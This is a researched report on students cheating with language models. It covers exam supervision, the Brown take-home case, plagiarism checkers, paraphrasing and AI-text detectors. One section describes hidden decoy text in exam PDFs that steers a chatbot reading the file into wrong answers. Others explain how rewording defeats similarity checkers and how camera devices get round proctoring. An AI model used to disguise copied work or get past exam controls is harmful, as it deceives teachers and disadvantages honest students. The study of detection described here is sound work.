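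Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation predicts both the fall under supervision and the rise without it. This seems too strong, because the rise shows that students use AI during the test, but the fall could still have a separate cause. The records start in the third quarter of 2020, so all the data from before ChatGPT come from during or just after the pandemic. Students who sat the test in 2025 had been through several disrupted years of school, which may have hurt their word problems more than their graphs. The researchers also can't follow individuals, so they don't know whether the students who used AI in practice are the ones who failed later. Four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although the finding that ALEKS users remember less doesn't favor the company.

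Experiments that randomly assign access to AI can settle some of this. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Rismanchian and colleagues describe, about 1,000 high school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. The students with access did 48% better than the others while they had it and 17% worse in an exam without it. This closely matches the ALEKS pattern, though the trial lasted only one semester.

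AI can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic under supervision and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Everyone then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. The students who had used AI scored higher on the first tests and kept a smaller advantage after a week. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them.

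The tutoring result makes it harder to rule out honest learning as a reason for rising grades. However, students who learn with a chatbot should do better in exams as well as in homework, but in Texas the increase was almost entirely in courses with a lot of homework. The tutoring result is also uncertain because the students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked it to explain things may simply have been the ones who wanted to understand the topic.

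## Take-home and online exams

How well an exam keeps LLMs out depends on the kind of exam. In a take-home exam, students get the questions and a deadline, from a few hours to several days, and promise to follow the rules. In a remotely proctored exam, they also work at home, but a webcam and software on their computer monitor them. In a traditional exam, they sit in a room with an invigilator, although they now often type their answers. Many institutions introduced remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and kept them afterwards.

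| Format | What stands in the way | How a model can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home exam | A promise | The student uploads the paper or pastes in the questions |
| Remotely proctored exam | A webcam, a microphone and a recording of the screen | A browser assistant that reads the page, or a second device outside the camera's view that photographs the question |
| Exam in a room | An invigilator, and sometimes software that blocks other programs | Glasses or a calculator with a camera, a hidden phone, or a browser assistant on a computer that nobody has locked down |

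Photographing exam questions is an old way to cheat. FindLaw quotes an executive of the test-security firm Caveon, who says that cheating rings use hidden cameras in both in-person and online exams, and sometimes take over a candidate's computer and answer for them. A model that reads images replaces the expert a ring needs to answer the questions, so one student with a phone can now cheat this way alone. Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight*, describes calculators with cameras and built-in AI, and glasses that can supply answers without the teacher knowing.

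### How well models do in exams

In 2023, Peter Scarfe and fellow psychologists at the University of Reading tested whether an LLM could pass their own department's exams unnoticed. They invented 33 students and submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to online take-home exams in five undergraduate modules. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to identify 94% of the AI submissions and gave them marks about half a grade higher on average than real students' work. Real students did better only in the final-year module. The team published the results in 2024, and Akçapınar (2026) cites the missed submissions and higher marks as evidence of the threat to exams in *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*.

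The markers had no particular reason to look for AI-written scripts, and one with a vague suspicion may not have bothered to report it. Because these are normal conditions, the study was a fair test of the exam system, but it is weaker evidence of what an alert marker could spot. It covered one department and a model that is now several generations old.

LLMs' marks on law exams have risen since early 2023, according to *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, Sag's open letter to colleagues at Emory University's law school. In January 2023 ChatGPT averaged a C+ on four real finals at Minnesota. Two months later GPT-4 scored above every state's pass mark on the bar exam. Law professors at Maryland then tried successive OpenAI models on their own finals. On eight exams, o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, and by 2026 the models had levelled off in the A range.

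Sag points out that these tests used very simple prompts, while a determined student would also supply the casebook, the syllabus and their notes. Sag is certain of acing any ordinary law exam, while learning almost nothing, if given 24 hours, the course materials and an AI agent. Nobody has tested this claim, but the Maryland grades make it easy to believe.

Multiple-choice exams are no safer. A review that Akçapınar cites found that GPT-4 passed most of the university multiple-choice exams in the studies reviewed. These exams also give markers no prose that might raise suspicion.

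### The Brown midterm

In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University in Rhode Island, gave his first take-home exam in 34 years there. In December 2025 a gunman had killed two students on campus and wounded nine, two of them Serrano's students. Serrano chose a take-home exam so that anxious students would not have to sit in a classroom. It was a closed-book midterm with practically unlimited time in Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory, an advanced course. Pascual (2026) explains in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* that Serrano changed some assumptions of the models taught in class and asked students to show whether certain statements were still true.

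Serrano made the midterm harder than usual because students had so much time. In earlier years the average had been between 65 and 80. This time it was 96, and 40 of the 86 students scored 100.

Serrano and the graders then gave ChatGPT the questions. It produced a convoluted proof by contradiction for a statement with a simple direct proof, as many students had. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* reports that students who often studied together handed in "absolutely identical" exams and lost points on the same questions.

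Serrano told the class that the final would be in person, and that the midterm would count only if the marks on the two exams were similar. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. The other 59 averaged 48.6, the lowest result in the course's history, and 19 of them failed. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, three students with perfect midterms scored zero. Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* reports that only two students came within 10% of their midterm mark. Serrano voided the midterm and estimated that at least 50 students had cheated.

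#### Could anything else explain the drop?

The course had never had more than 30 students, and once had eight, and they tended to be very good. Serrano suspects that enrolment roughly tripled because the syllabus promised take-home exams. Students who came for the exam format were probably weaker on average than the enthusiasts who usually took the course, so we would expect somewhat poor results on the final even if nobody had cheated. But the midterm results are then harder to explain, because a weaker class would have had to outscore every earlier class on a harder exam.

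The larger class limits how far we can generalize from this case to other courses. If students chose this course because they could take its exams at home, some may have chosen it because they could use AI. A compulsory course with the same exam might have had a smaller share of cheaters.

The two exams also had different questions, and students had three hours for the final but no time limit on the midterm. Proofs can take a long time to find, so an honest student could do much better without a time limit. Some students may also have studied less because they expected a take-home final, and others may have been as anxious in the exam room as Serrano had feared. Together these factors could account for a good part of the 47-point fall. They don't explain why so many students chose the same contrived proof, and only extraordinary anxiety could turn a perfect midterm into a zero.

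The Next Web's *We cannot choose to become idiots* reports, citing El País, that 22 of the 27 students who left had scored 100 on the midterm. That is 81%, compared with 18 of the 59 who stayed, or 31%. Students who had honestly earned full marks had the least to fear from another exam on the same course. Some students may have left for unrelated reasons or because they were anxious about the exam, but those reasons would have to apply much more often to students with perfect scores to explain the gap. This seems the strongest evidence in the case. The average of 48.6 on the final probably overstates how well the whole class would have done, since many of the students likely to do worst never sat it.

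So there was almost certainly cheating on a large scale, but it is less clear how many students used AI themselves. The identical exams suggest that some worked together, and one student could have asked ChatGPT and passed the answer to friends. Others may have opened the textbook, which a closed-book exam also forbids. Serrano's estimate of 50 is reasonable given the overall pattern, but nobody has confirmed it case by case.

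#### What Brown did

Serrano sent the marks to Brown's academic code committee in May. According to an Inside Higher Ed report quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026), he got no response until he went public in late June. The committee then asked for a separate complaint against each suspected student, with a copy of the exam. Serrano called this ridiculous. Brown replied that it investigates allegations the same way whether they involve one student or several, and that he had not supplied the details.

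Brown has a point, because comparing two sets of marks can show that a class cheated without showing which students did. Serrano's complaint was also fair, since building dozens of individual cases is a lot of work for one teacher. Voiding the midterm removed the benefit of cheating without accusing anybody. It also helped honest students. Sag points to one student whose two marks were fairly close, and whose midterm mark would have been the worst in the class had it counted.

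A Brown committee on AI in teaching published its report in July and advised faculty to "de-emphasize punishment". It had searched almost 3,000 syllabi and found that more than half didn't mention AI. The committee's co-chair, Michael Littman, said in Brown University's *Q&A* (2026) that it is hard to hold students to a standard that nobody has stated. That is true of a lot of coursework but hardly of this exam, which was closed-book and for which the students had signed an integrity pledge.

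### What exam software records

Serrano had only the finished papers to examine, but when students take an exam on a computer, the software can also log what they do during it. Akçapınar studied the logs of 52 first-year students at a Turkish university who took a supervised programming final in a computer laboratory. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions, one at a time and in random order, and could not go back. They were told to keep only the exam open and warned that the system would record their actions.

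The logs contain three kinds of event that students had no legitimate reason to cause:

- copying a question or an answer option;
- moving from the exam window to another tab or program;
- right-clicking, which can call up a browser assistant.

Any of these marked a question as suspicious. Akçapınar labelled students high-risk if they had at least five suspicious questions, which gave 23 of the 52, or 44%. An earlier study of the same students and exam put the figure at about a third. It counted text selection, right-clicks and window changes over the whole exam and used an algorithm to group the students. Both studies analysed the same behaviour, so the difference comes entirely from the method.

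The exact cutoff matters little in the newer method. Twenty-five students had no suspicious questions and four had one or two, while most of the 23 flagged students had them in more than half the exam. The flagged students' marks also look suspicious. Thirteen of them scored 80 or more, while the best of the other 29 students scored 76. Yet in the first eight weeks of the course, the flagged students had viewed about half as many course pages as the others and submitted fewer than half as many assignments.

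An experienced programmer might also skip the course materials and do well in the exam, but that wouldn't explain why they kept leaving the exam window. The bigger weakness is that the log shows that a student left the window but not where they went. They could have gone to a chatbot, lecture notes or a search engine, and only the chatbot involves a model. The log also misses anyone who used a phone. Akçapınar calls the label a proxy for risk and says it doesn't identify cheats. The data are good evidence that many students in this room broke the exam rules, but weak evidence of how many used AI.

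Akçapınar then tested whether coursework activity could predict the labels before the exam. The best model classified 73% of students correctly, compared with 56% for labelling everyone low-risk. A more sensitive setting found 21 of the 23 high-risk students but also flagged 14 of the 29 others. The labels are themselves guesses, so Akçapınar recommends using the predictions only to offer students help.

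#### Watching students use AI with permission

A screen recording is better evidence, because a reviewer can see whether the other window is ChatGPT or the student's notes. *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes an experiment that used such recordings at Georgia Tech in spring 2025. Researchers randomly divided the 112 students in a graduate statistics course into two groups. One group could use AI only on the first of two multiple-choice midterms, and the other only on the second. Everyone could use course materials, and nobody could copy and paste. Remote proctoring software recorded the screen, webcam and sound, and three people reviewed the recordings question by question.

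On the first midterm, students with AI did no better than those without. On the second, their median mark was significantly higher. The researchers suggest that the second group had learned from the first group's experience and had more time to prepare. They also report gains among both weaker and stronger students on the second exam, but the ranges in their table overlap, so these gains are less certain.

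Using AI more often or for longer didn't predict better marks. A student who is lost may consult a chatbot constantly, while one who knows the material may check only one doubtful answer. The number of suspicious events in an exam log is therefore a poor guide to how much a student gained.

The experiment probably understates how much a student could gain by cheating today. These students had to type out their questions, used models from early 2025 and were responsible for checking the answers. The researchers cite a study of graduate bioprocess engineering exams in which students who used AI improved their scores by 36% on average.

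### The end of remote exams

Two large professional bodies have now largely stopped examining people at home. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) stopped most remote exams in March 2026. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* says that, except for one diploma in sustainability, only students in countries without an exam centre can still take them. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that safeguards could no longer keep up with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. According to Starling Insights' *ACCA Ends Remote Exams Amid Cheating Concerns* (2026), one student told the Financial Times about a friend who had cheated by photographing the questions.

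In February 2026 the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) announced that almost all candidates for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, would have to take it at a test centre from August (TaxProf Blog, *LSAC Ends Remote Testing Option*, 2026). AI was at most part of the reason. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the change to businesses in mainland China that sold cheating services for the remote test.

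LSAC's head of test operations says in *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) that remote candidates made up 40% of the total but accounted for most of the scores that LSAC held back for checking. A remote score was therefore at least one and a half times as likely to be held as one from a test centre. A hold only means that LSAC is checking a score, and technical trouble at home may cause some holds, so these figures don't measure cheating.

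The basic weakness of remote proctoring is that candidates control the room. The software can record what happens on the computer it runs on, and the webcam shows what is in front of it, so a candidate can put a second device where neither will detect it. Proctors can ask candidates to show the room with the camera, but they can't keep checking every corner for three hours, and tighter surveillance means filming people's bedrooms. Invigilators in an exam hall choose the room and can walk round it.

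### Back to the exam room

Universities are also moving away from take-home exams. At Princeton, the number of take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later, according to a Daily Princetonian count quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association. The economics department now holds only in-person finals. The number of papers, projects and presentations rose, so other unsupervised work that is just as open to AI may have replaced some of the take-home exams.

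At Princeton, even in-person exams had no proctor. Under an honor code from 1893, the teacher handed out the papers and left, and students were supposed to report anyone who cheated. Gioino (2026) reports in *Humanity has chosen to become idiots* that the faculty voted in May 2026 to put a proctor in every exam room from July. Stanford, which also has an honor code, began allowing proctors this year.

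Some students welcome the change. One Princeton student told Princeton Alumni Weekly in *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* that the average on a take-home exam in an advanced course had been suspiciously high, and that many friends now avoid courses with take-home exams. This is the reverse of what happened at Brown, but it is understandable for students who do their own work and compete with others who may not.

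At Brown, Serrano has permanently stopped giving take-home exams and will no longer count weekly homework towards the grade. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, another economist there, has reduced the weight of homework after seeing "perfect performance" on it and poor performance on tests. Results from the ALEKS placement tests also support this approach, since students got faster at word problems only when nobody supervised them.

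### Exam papers with hidden decoys

Some researchers are trying to make the exam paper itself resist AI. *DOPE* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Arizona State University, describes a method that exploits the difference between the text a document displays and the text a computer reads from it. A PDF can show a student the real question while a chatbot that receives the file reads a decoy and answers that instead.

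The method uses an LLM to write the decoys. For a multiple-choice question, it rewrites the question so that one of the wrong options becomes correct. For a true-or-false question, it reverses the truth of the statement, and for a longer answer it changes the focus, perhaps to another period. A student who copies the chatbot's answers will then make predictable mistakes. The system scores each student's exam by how well the answers match the decoys:

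$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,m_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $m_i$, between 0 and 1, is how closely answer $i$ matches its decoy, as judged by another LLM. The weight $w_i$ depends on the length of the answer. If eight of ten equally weighted answers match their decoys completely and the other two don't match at all, the score is 0.8. The system flags any score above a set threshold.

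The researchers built 1,826 exams and gave them to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest from late 2025. In 96.3% of attempts, the model either failed to complete the exam or gave answers that followed the decoys. The system detected 91.4% of the AI-assisted exams and wrongly flagged 8.7% of the others.

That error rate is too high to justify accusing anyone. Suppose 20 students in a class of 200 upload the paper to a chatbot. The system would catch about 18 of them, but it would also flag about 16 of the 180 honest students. Weak students may be most at risk of being wrongly flagged, because a wrong answer to a true-or-false question always matches the decoy, and a wrong multiple-choice answer adds something to the score even if it isn't the decoy. Students must also briefly justify these answers in writing, which should help distinguish mistakes from copied answers.

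Hidden text gives weaker protection when a student copies only the visible text, as Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge. It should protect even less against a photograph of the page, which contains only what the student sees. A screen reader may also read the hidden text aloud and give blind students the wrong question. Shekhar and colleagues had 12 graduate students check that the altered papers looked normal, which doesn't address this problem. Hidden decoys may still be worth using to deter the laziest cheating, if teachers can give blind students a clean copy.

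### What supervised exams cost

Travel is the most obvious drawback of in-person exams. LSAC found that 93% of its American candidates from November 2025 lived within an hour of a test centre and 99.7% within three hours. It allows remote tests for people who live further away and for some disabled candidates, such as those who need a person to read the questions aloud. ACCA students seem to have a harder time. In PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students said that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none, and one described a 280-mile round trip.

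Supervision also takes staff and rooms, and more of both when disabled students get extra time and private rooms. In one of Sag's recent classes, a third of the students had extra time, usually 50% more. Sag has heard from students that others bragged about using AI in unsupervised private rooms. Sag calls this hearsay, but a university that moves exams in person to keep AI out needs to supervise those rooms too.

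A supervised exam may also measure the wrong thing, such as typing speed. The traditional law exam contains more issues than anyone can cover in the time, which rewards fast typists. Sag cites a study in which law students typed between 21 and 108 words a minute. Extra time is also a large advantage on such an exam. One student with double time told Sag that, without a word limit, he would have written 6,000 words by putting his notes into the answer.

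Sag proposes a closed-book exam with a tight word limit, such as 1,500 words in three hours, though an average student could type at least 2,500 in that time. Students would have to choose what matters, and extra time would give them less of an advantage. This seems sensible for courses that test knowledge of the law, but Sag has no easy answer for legal writing or seminars. Serrano's midterm is also hard to replace, because students can't spend days on a difficult proof in an exam hall.

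## Paraphrasing and the limits of similarity checkers

Many courses still set take-home essays, which universities run through similarity checkers such as Turnitin. These programs look for shared wording, so they can miss a copied passage if somebody rewords it first. Students used to reword passages by hand, which was slow, or with crude software, which produced odd prose. An LLM does it fluently in seconds.

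### How text matching works

Suppose our history student copies this sentence from a website: "The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many small landowners, tenant farmers and shopkeepers." A checker typically converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation and cuts the text into overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. With five-word sequences, the first is "the reform act of 1832" and the second is "reform act of 1832 gave". This 16-word sentence has 12 such sequences.

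The program uses a formula to convert each sequence into a number, called its fingerprint. Identical sequences always get the same number, and different ones almost never do. The program looks up these numbers in an index of web pages, publications and earlier student papers, of which Turnitin held 1.9 billion in June 2025. It then joins neighbouring matches into passages and reports what share of the essay they cover. Turnitin doesn't publish its exact method, but fingerprinting is the most widely used one.

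| Version | Sentence in the essay | Original sequences that survive | Words inside a matching run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many small landowners, tenant farmers and shopkeepers. | 12 of 12 | 16 of 16 |
| Synonyms swapped | The Reform Act of 1832 gave the ballot to numerous small landowners, tenant farmers and merchants. | 4 of 12 | 12 of 16 |
| Fully rewritten | Thanks to the 1832 Reform Act, tenant farmers, shopkeepers and owners of modest plots could now vote. | 0 of 12 | 0 of 17 |

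Changing three words eliminated eight of the five-word sequences, because a changed word breaks every sequence that contains it. The four remaining sequences cover 12 of the 16 words, so a checker that counted every five-word match would report 75%. A checker that ignored runs shorter than eight words would find no match. The rewritten sentence shares no five-word sequence with the original, although 11 of its 17 words appear there.

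There are good reasons for checkers to ignore short runs. "The Reform Act of 1832" is a five-word match that almost any honest essay on the subject would produce. Storing every fingerprint would also make the index much larger than the documents themselves. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes how to store only some of them, and MOSS, the checker for programs, uses the same method. The method works on runs of characters, but the same idea applies to words.

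The program looks at, for example, four consecutive fingerprints, keeps the smallest, then moves along by one and repeats. If our sentence had the fingerprints 61, 23, 88, 40, 17, 95, 52, 70, 34, 81, 12 and 66, the program would keep 23, 17, 34 and 12. With these settings, any copied run of eight words or more will always share at least one stored fingerprint with its source. The longest unchanged run in the synonym version is seven words, so the program might miss it.

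Schleimer and colleagues had apparently never seen a false match in MOSS. A match is therefore very good evidence that two texts share wording, but properly quoted passages also match, so somebody has to read the report. A low score is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the program found no long enough run of shared wording in the documents it had indexed.

### Synonyms and tortured phrases

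The oldest way to disguise copying is patchwriting, in which a student keeps a source's sentences and changes some of the words. It isn't always deliberate, since people who only half understand a text tend to stay close to its wording. Patchwriting a whole essay takes so long that the student saves little time by copying. Translation software made it quicker to disguise copied text. An English translation of a German article shares hardly any word sequences with the original, and translating a passage into another language and back usually changes some of its wording.

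Word-swapping tools automatically replace words with synonyms, without using a second language. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran patchwritten documents through two of these tools, one of them in two versions. PlagScan, a checker now part of Turnitin, found 19% of the plagiarism after the version that probably changed the fewest words, and found none after the other two. Turnitin did better, matching 74%, 50% and 31% of the text on average.

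Those shares are for whole documents, and a student who copies only part of an essay gets a lower similarity score. If three paragraphs in ten are copied and 31% of their text still matches, the essay scores about 9%, which a marker could easily attribute to quotations and references. The researchers concluded that copying a few paragraphs and running them through such a tool often keeps the score too low for a checker to report.

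The weakness of these tools was the prose they produced. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave that name to the strange expressions they had begun to find in published papers in place of standard terms. "Artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" had become "flag to clamor" and "random forest", a statistical method, had become "arbitrary timberland". When they put the correct terms into a free rewriting website, it produced the same phrases. The website replaced words one by one, which destroys the meaning of a fixed term.

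In one of their cases, a paper on logistics contained a section that seemed to consist of reworded abstracts, including those of two papers in its own reference list. The abbreviation CNN, for a kind of neural network, had become "Cable News Network", and the delivery company UPS had become "Uninterruptible Power Supply". However, the rewording had not changed the results, so a reader could match accuracy figures such as 89.97% and 84.02% to the original abstract.

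Cabanac and Labbé then searched the literature for such phrases. The Problematic Paper Screener checks about 130 million articles for a list of more than 7,000 of them, according to *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* (Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025). By January 2025 it had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each (Cabanac, 2025, *Problematic Paper Screener*).

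The screener's own page, IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, lists articles with at least five tortured phrases or one obvious one. The threshold is five because a phrase like "enormous information" can be innocent. The listed articles make up only 3% of those with any match.

*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) argues that tortured phrases don't come from writing English as a second language. This seems right for people who write their own English, since a computer scientist anywhere will have read "random forest" many times. It is less certain for people who write in Chinese and use translation software, which Cabanac and colleagues considered a possible source of the phrases. Even a paper full of them therefore needs a human check, preferably one that finds the original text.

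### What language models changed

An LLM rewrites the whole passage instead of replacing words one at a time. It can merge two sentences or start from the conclusion, and it normally leaves a term like "random forest" alone because the term is common in its training text. A fluent rewrite therefore removes the word sequences that a checker matches without introducing the absurd synonyms that a reader would notice.

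*Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, predicted that LLMs would take over the production of fake papers and so eliminate the main sources of tortured phrases. The dates fit so far, since Clausse and colleagues describe 2020 to 2022 as the period with the most flagged articles, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of it. But several publishers now use the screener, some of them to check manuscripts before publication, which would also reduce the number of new cases. Either change could reduce new cases without any fall in copying.

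### Three acts behind one score

A low similarity score can come from three quite different uses of an LLM, as well as from honest work.

| What the student did | What they took | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Had a model reword a source and didn't cite it | The ideas, the evidence and often the order of the argument | The author of the source |
| Had a model reword their own draft | The wording | No other author |
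| Had a model write the text | The argument and the wording | Usually nobody identifiable |

The first is ordinary plagiarism, even if every word is changed. If the student who copied the Reform Act sentence had cited the website, the rewritten version would be a normal paraphrase, although a course might still object to the use of a model. The second takes nothing from another writer, so the only issues are whether the course allows it and whether the student has to declare it. A student who rewords an essay that already earned marks in another course also takes nothing from anyone else, but claims credit twice. In the third, the student misrepresents who did the work, and there is normally no original to find.

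The line between the first and the third is not always clear, because a model can reword an existing work without telling the user. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) examined an LLM-written research proposal that an earlier study had presented as a good example of the model's ideas. Experts asked to look for plagiarism traced it to an existing paper, whose authors agreed. The earlier study's reviewers had missed this, probably because they were judging whether the idea was new and workable, not searching for its source. A student using a generated essay could likewise pass on a historian's argument without having heard of the historian.

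### Searching by meaning

Since rewriting changes words more than meaning, researchers have tried comparing meanings. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

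The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *ARB* (2026) tests AI-text detectors, which rewriting also weakens. Its human texts and their LLM rewrites had a word overlap of only 0.46 but a similarity in meaning of 0.89. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), the similarity in meaning between texts and their rewrites averaged above 0.93, while for randomly paired texts it was typically below 0.75.

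Random pairs are an easy comparison, though. If two hundred students answer the same question about the Reform Act, their essays will be similar in meaning even if nobody copied, and a checker has to distinguish that similarity from plagiarism.

#### Telling plagiarism from resemblance

PAN, a long-running series of text analysis competitions, revived its plagiarism task in 2025 to test this. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) describe the task in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*. They paired scientific papers on similar subjects and replaced paragraphs in one with LLM-reworded paragraphs from the other. They built about 78,000 pairs, and the competing programs had to find the reworded paragraphs and match them to their sources.

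A 2012 program that looks for shared word sequences found only 5 to 8% of the plagiarised text, depending on the averaging method. On the older test collection it was built for, it found 24 to 35%, and almost everything it flagged was plagiarised. The best embedding method found about 82%, but only 45 to 58% of what it flagged was plagiarised. That might be accurate enough to show a marker where to look, but a university couldn't base an accusation on it.

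The researchers also included pairs without any plagiarism, in which an LLM had reworded some of a paper's own paragraphs. This is the second act in the table, and a good checker should ignore it. Two of the simpler embedding methods flagged these paragraphs more often than the plagiarised ones, one of them twice as often, probably because the papers in each pair were already about similar things. The competitors' own programs flagged the non-plagiarised paragraphs less often than the plagiarised ones.

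The test was artificial, as Greiner-Petter and colleagues acknowledge, because plagiarists don't usually start from somebody's finished paper and swap paragraphs into it. It was also easier in one respect than detecting plagiarism in practice, because each program received the source along with the suspicious paper.

#### Finding the source

The 2026 competition removed that help. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, used four LLMs to merge groups of two to four scientific papers into new papers, and asked competitors to find the sources among 100,000 articles. The main test used 200 merged papers. A second set of 543 came from a simpler process with fewer controls, which the researchers consider more realistic.

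| Search method | Sources among the first ten results, main test | Sources among the first ten results, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers in the text | 17.0% | 8.7% |
| Plain embeddings | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Keyword search | 57.7% | 55.0% |
| Best competitor | 85.4% | 79.7% |

Keyword search ranks articles by the words they share with the suspicious paper and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't need unbroken sequences of words, so it can use the kind of words that survived in the fully rewritten Reform Act sentence. It beat plain embeddings in the main test, probably because physics and computer science terms have few synonyms and survive heavy rewriting. The winner of the main test searched with one sentence at a time and combined keywords with embeddings. Its average ranking implies that the first result was a true source for at least 95% of the papers. That team didn't enter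 the second test, so the two figures in the last row come from different competitors.

I would expect lower results for student essays.

Two-thirds of the merged papers in the main test drew on physics, whereas an essay on the Reform Act shares its vocabulary with other pages on the subject. The researchers had also used other LLMs to select merged papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources. In the second set, which was not filtered this way, some papers had little or nothing in common with their supposed sources, and the researchers ask whether these still count as plagiarism.

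Both tests used only deliberately plagiarised papers, so they did not measure false alarms. A search also returns the ten closest articles for an honest paper, and a person then has to compare them with the paper. This is still much better than a similarity report of 0%, because a marker who has the source can show a panel that the paper makes the same argument in the same order.

Other researchers are developing methods that fall between matching exact words and comparing whole meanings. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches for sequences but lets a word match others close to it in meaning. When its developers had GPT-5.4 rewrite sentences to avoid direct plagiarism and then searched for the originals, it beat its predecessor by 9.8 percentage points. They attribute the gain partly to tolerating added and missing words. *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (2025) applies a similar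 idea to tortured phrases. It finds the likely source sentence, compares the tortured phrase with every run of one to five words in that sentence, and picks the closest in meaning.

### How many students use paraphrasing tools

The evidence on this is thin. The most direct figure comes from *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students* (Yang, 2026), which surveyed 359 students at one medical university in eastern China in September 2026. Of these students, 11.1% said they had used AI paraphrasing or translation to evade detection in the previous academic year. Given the sample size, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 15%.

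The sample may not be typical even of that university. Nobody recorded how many students received the link, and more than half of the respondents placed themselves in the top quarter of their class. Students also weren't asked what they were hiding, or from which kind of software. Only 5.0% admitted copying an assignment, report or paper, while 14.2% admitted handing in undeclared AI-generated work. This suggests that many of those who paraphrased were disguising generated text instead of a copied source, though some may have reworded web pages without thinking of it as copying a paper.

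Other surveys report higher figures for uses that are often innocent. In *The impact of AI on education and careers*, 42.4% of the 276 students who used AI for their degree had used it to paraphrase information, which includes putting a difficult article into simpler words for their own notes. Only 2.2% had used it to write a whole essay or report.

Qutieshat, Annamma and colleagues surveyed 454 final-year dental students in five countries for *Large language model use in dental education* (2026). To avoid plagiarism or maintain academic integrity, 43.1% said they used paraphrasing tools or "humanising" tools, which make generated text sound more like a person's. Only 9.2% disclosed the AI's contribution. Many students may sincerely believe that changing the words of a text stops it being plagiarism, and a university that judges work by its similarity score gives them some reason to think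 so.

One student interviewed for *How University students in Bangladesh engage with ChatGPT* said he always has software reword the text so that a similarity check will show close to 0%. He seems to be talking about text that ChatGPT wrote, which would usually have scored low anyway. Another student said that teachers there didn't normally check assignments with software, and that most students handed them in on paper.

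None of these studies separates students who reword a copied source from students who reword generated text or their own writing. Proven plagiarism has fallen at British universities, and so have matches between students' code at Purdue. Some of the decline may be due to copying that checkers no longer recognise, but neither set of records can show how much.

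## AI-text detectors and how accusations are decided

A similarity checker can show a panel the page that a student copied. Generated text usually has no such page, so many universities bought AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a model wrote a text and need no source to match. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026), Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, explains that a matched sentence with a publication date held up in a hearing, while a detector gives the university only a number that it has to defend.

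### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM writes by picking likely next words, so its prose tends to contain fewer surprises than a person's. The detector runs the essay through a language model of its own, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and combines the probabilities into one figure, the perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PP}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

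Here $N$ is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$. If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If the last two words were less expected, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, the perplexity would be 11.2. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, also makes small random changes to the text. These changes usually make machine-written text less probable, but their effect on human writing is less consistent.

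Detectors that look for predictable text need a language model to measure predictability, but no collection of sample essays. Their weakness is that some honest writing is predictable too, such as a lab method, a textbook definition or the plain sentences of someone writing in a third language.

Other detectors, including Turnitin's and Pangram's, are trained classifiers. Their developers collect many human and generated texts and train a program to tell them apart, much as a spam filter learns from sorted email. A classifier can use any feature that separates the two groups, but it needs new examples whenever AI companies change their models. The University of Kentucky, in its guidance for teachers, calls this a "constantly moving target".

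#### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the model's maker adds as the text is written. In a well-known 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key and the previous word divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words each time the model chooses a word, and the model leans slightly towards green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words and compare the total with chance:

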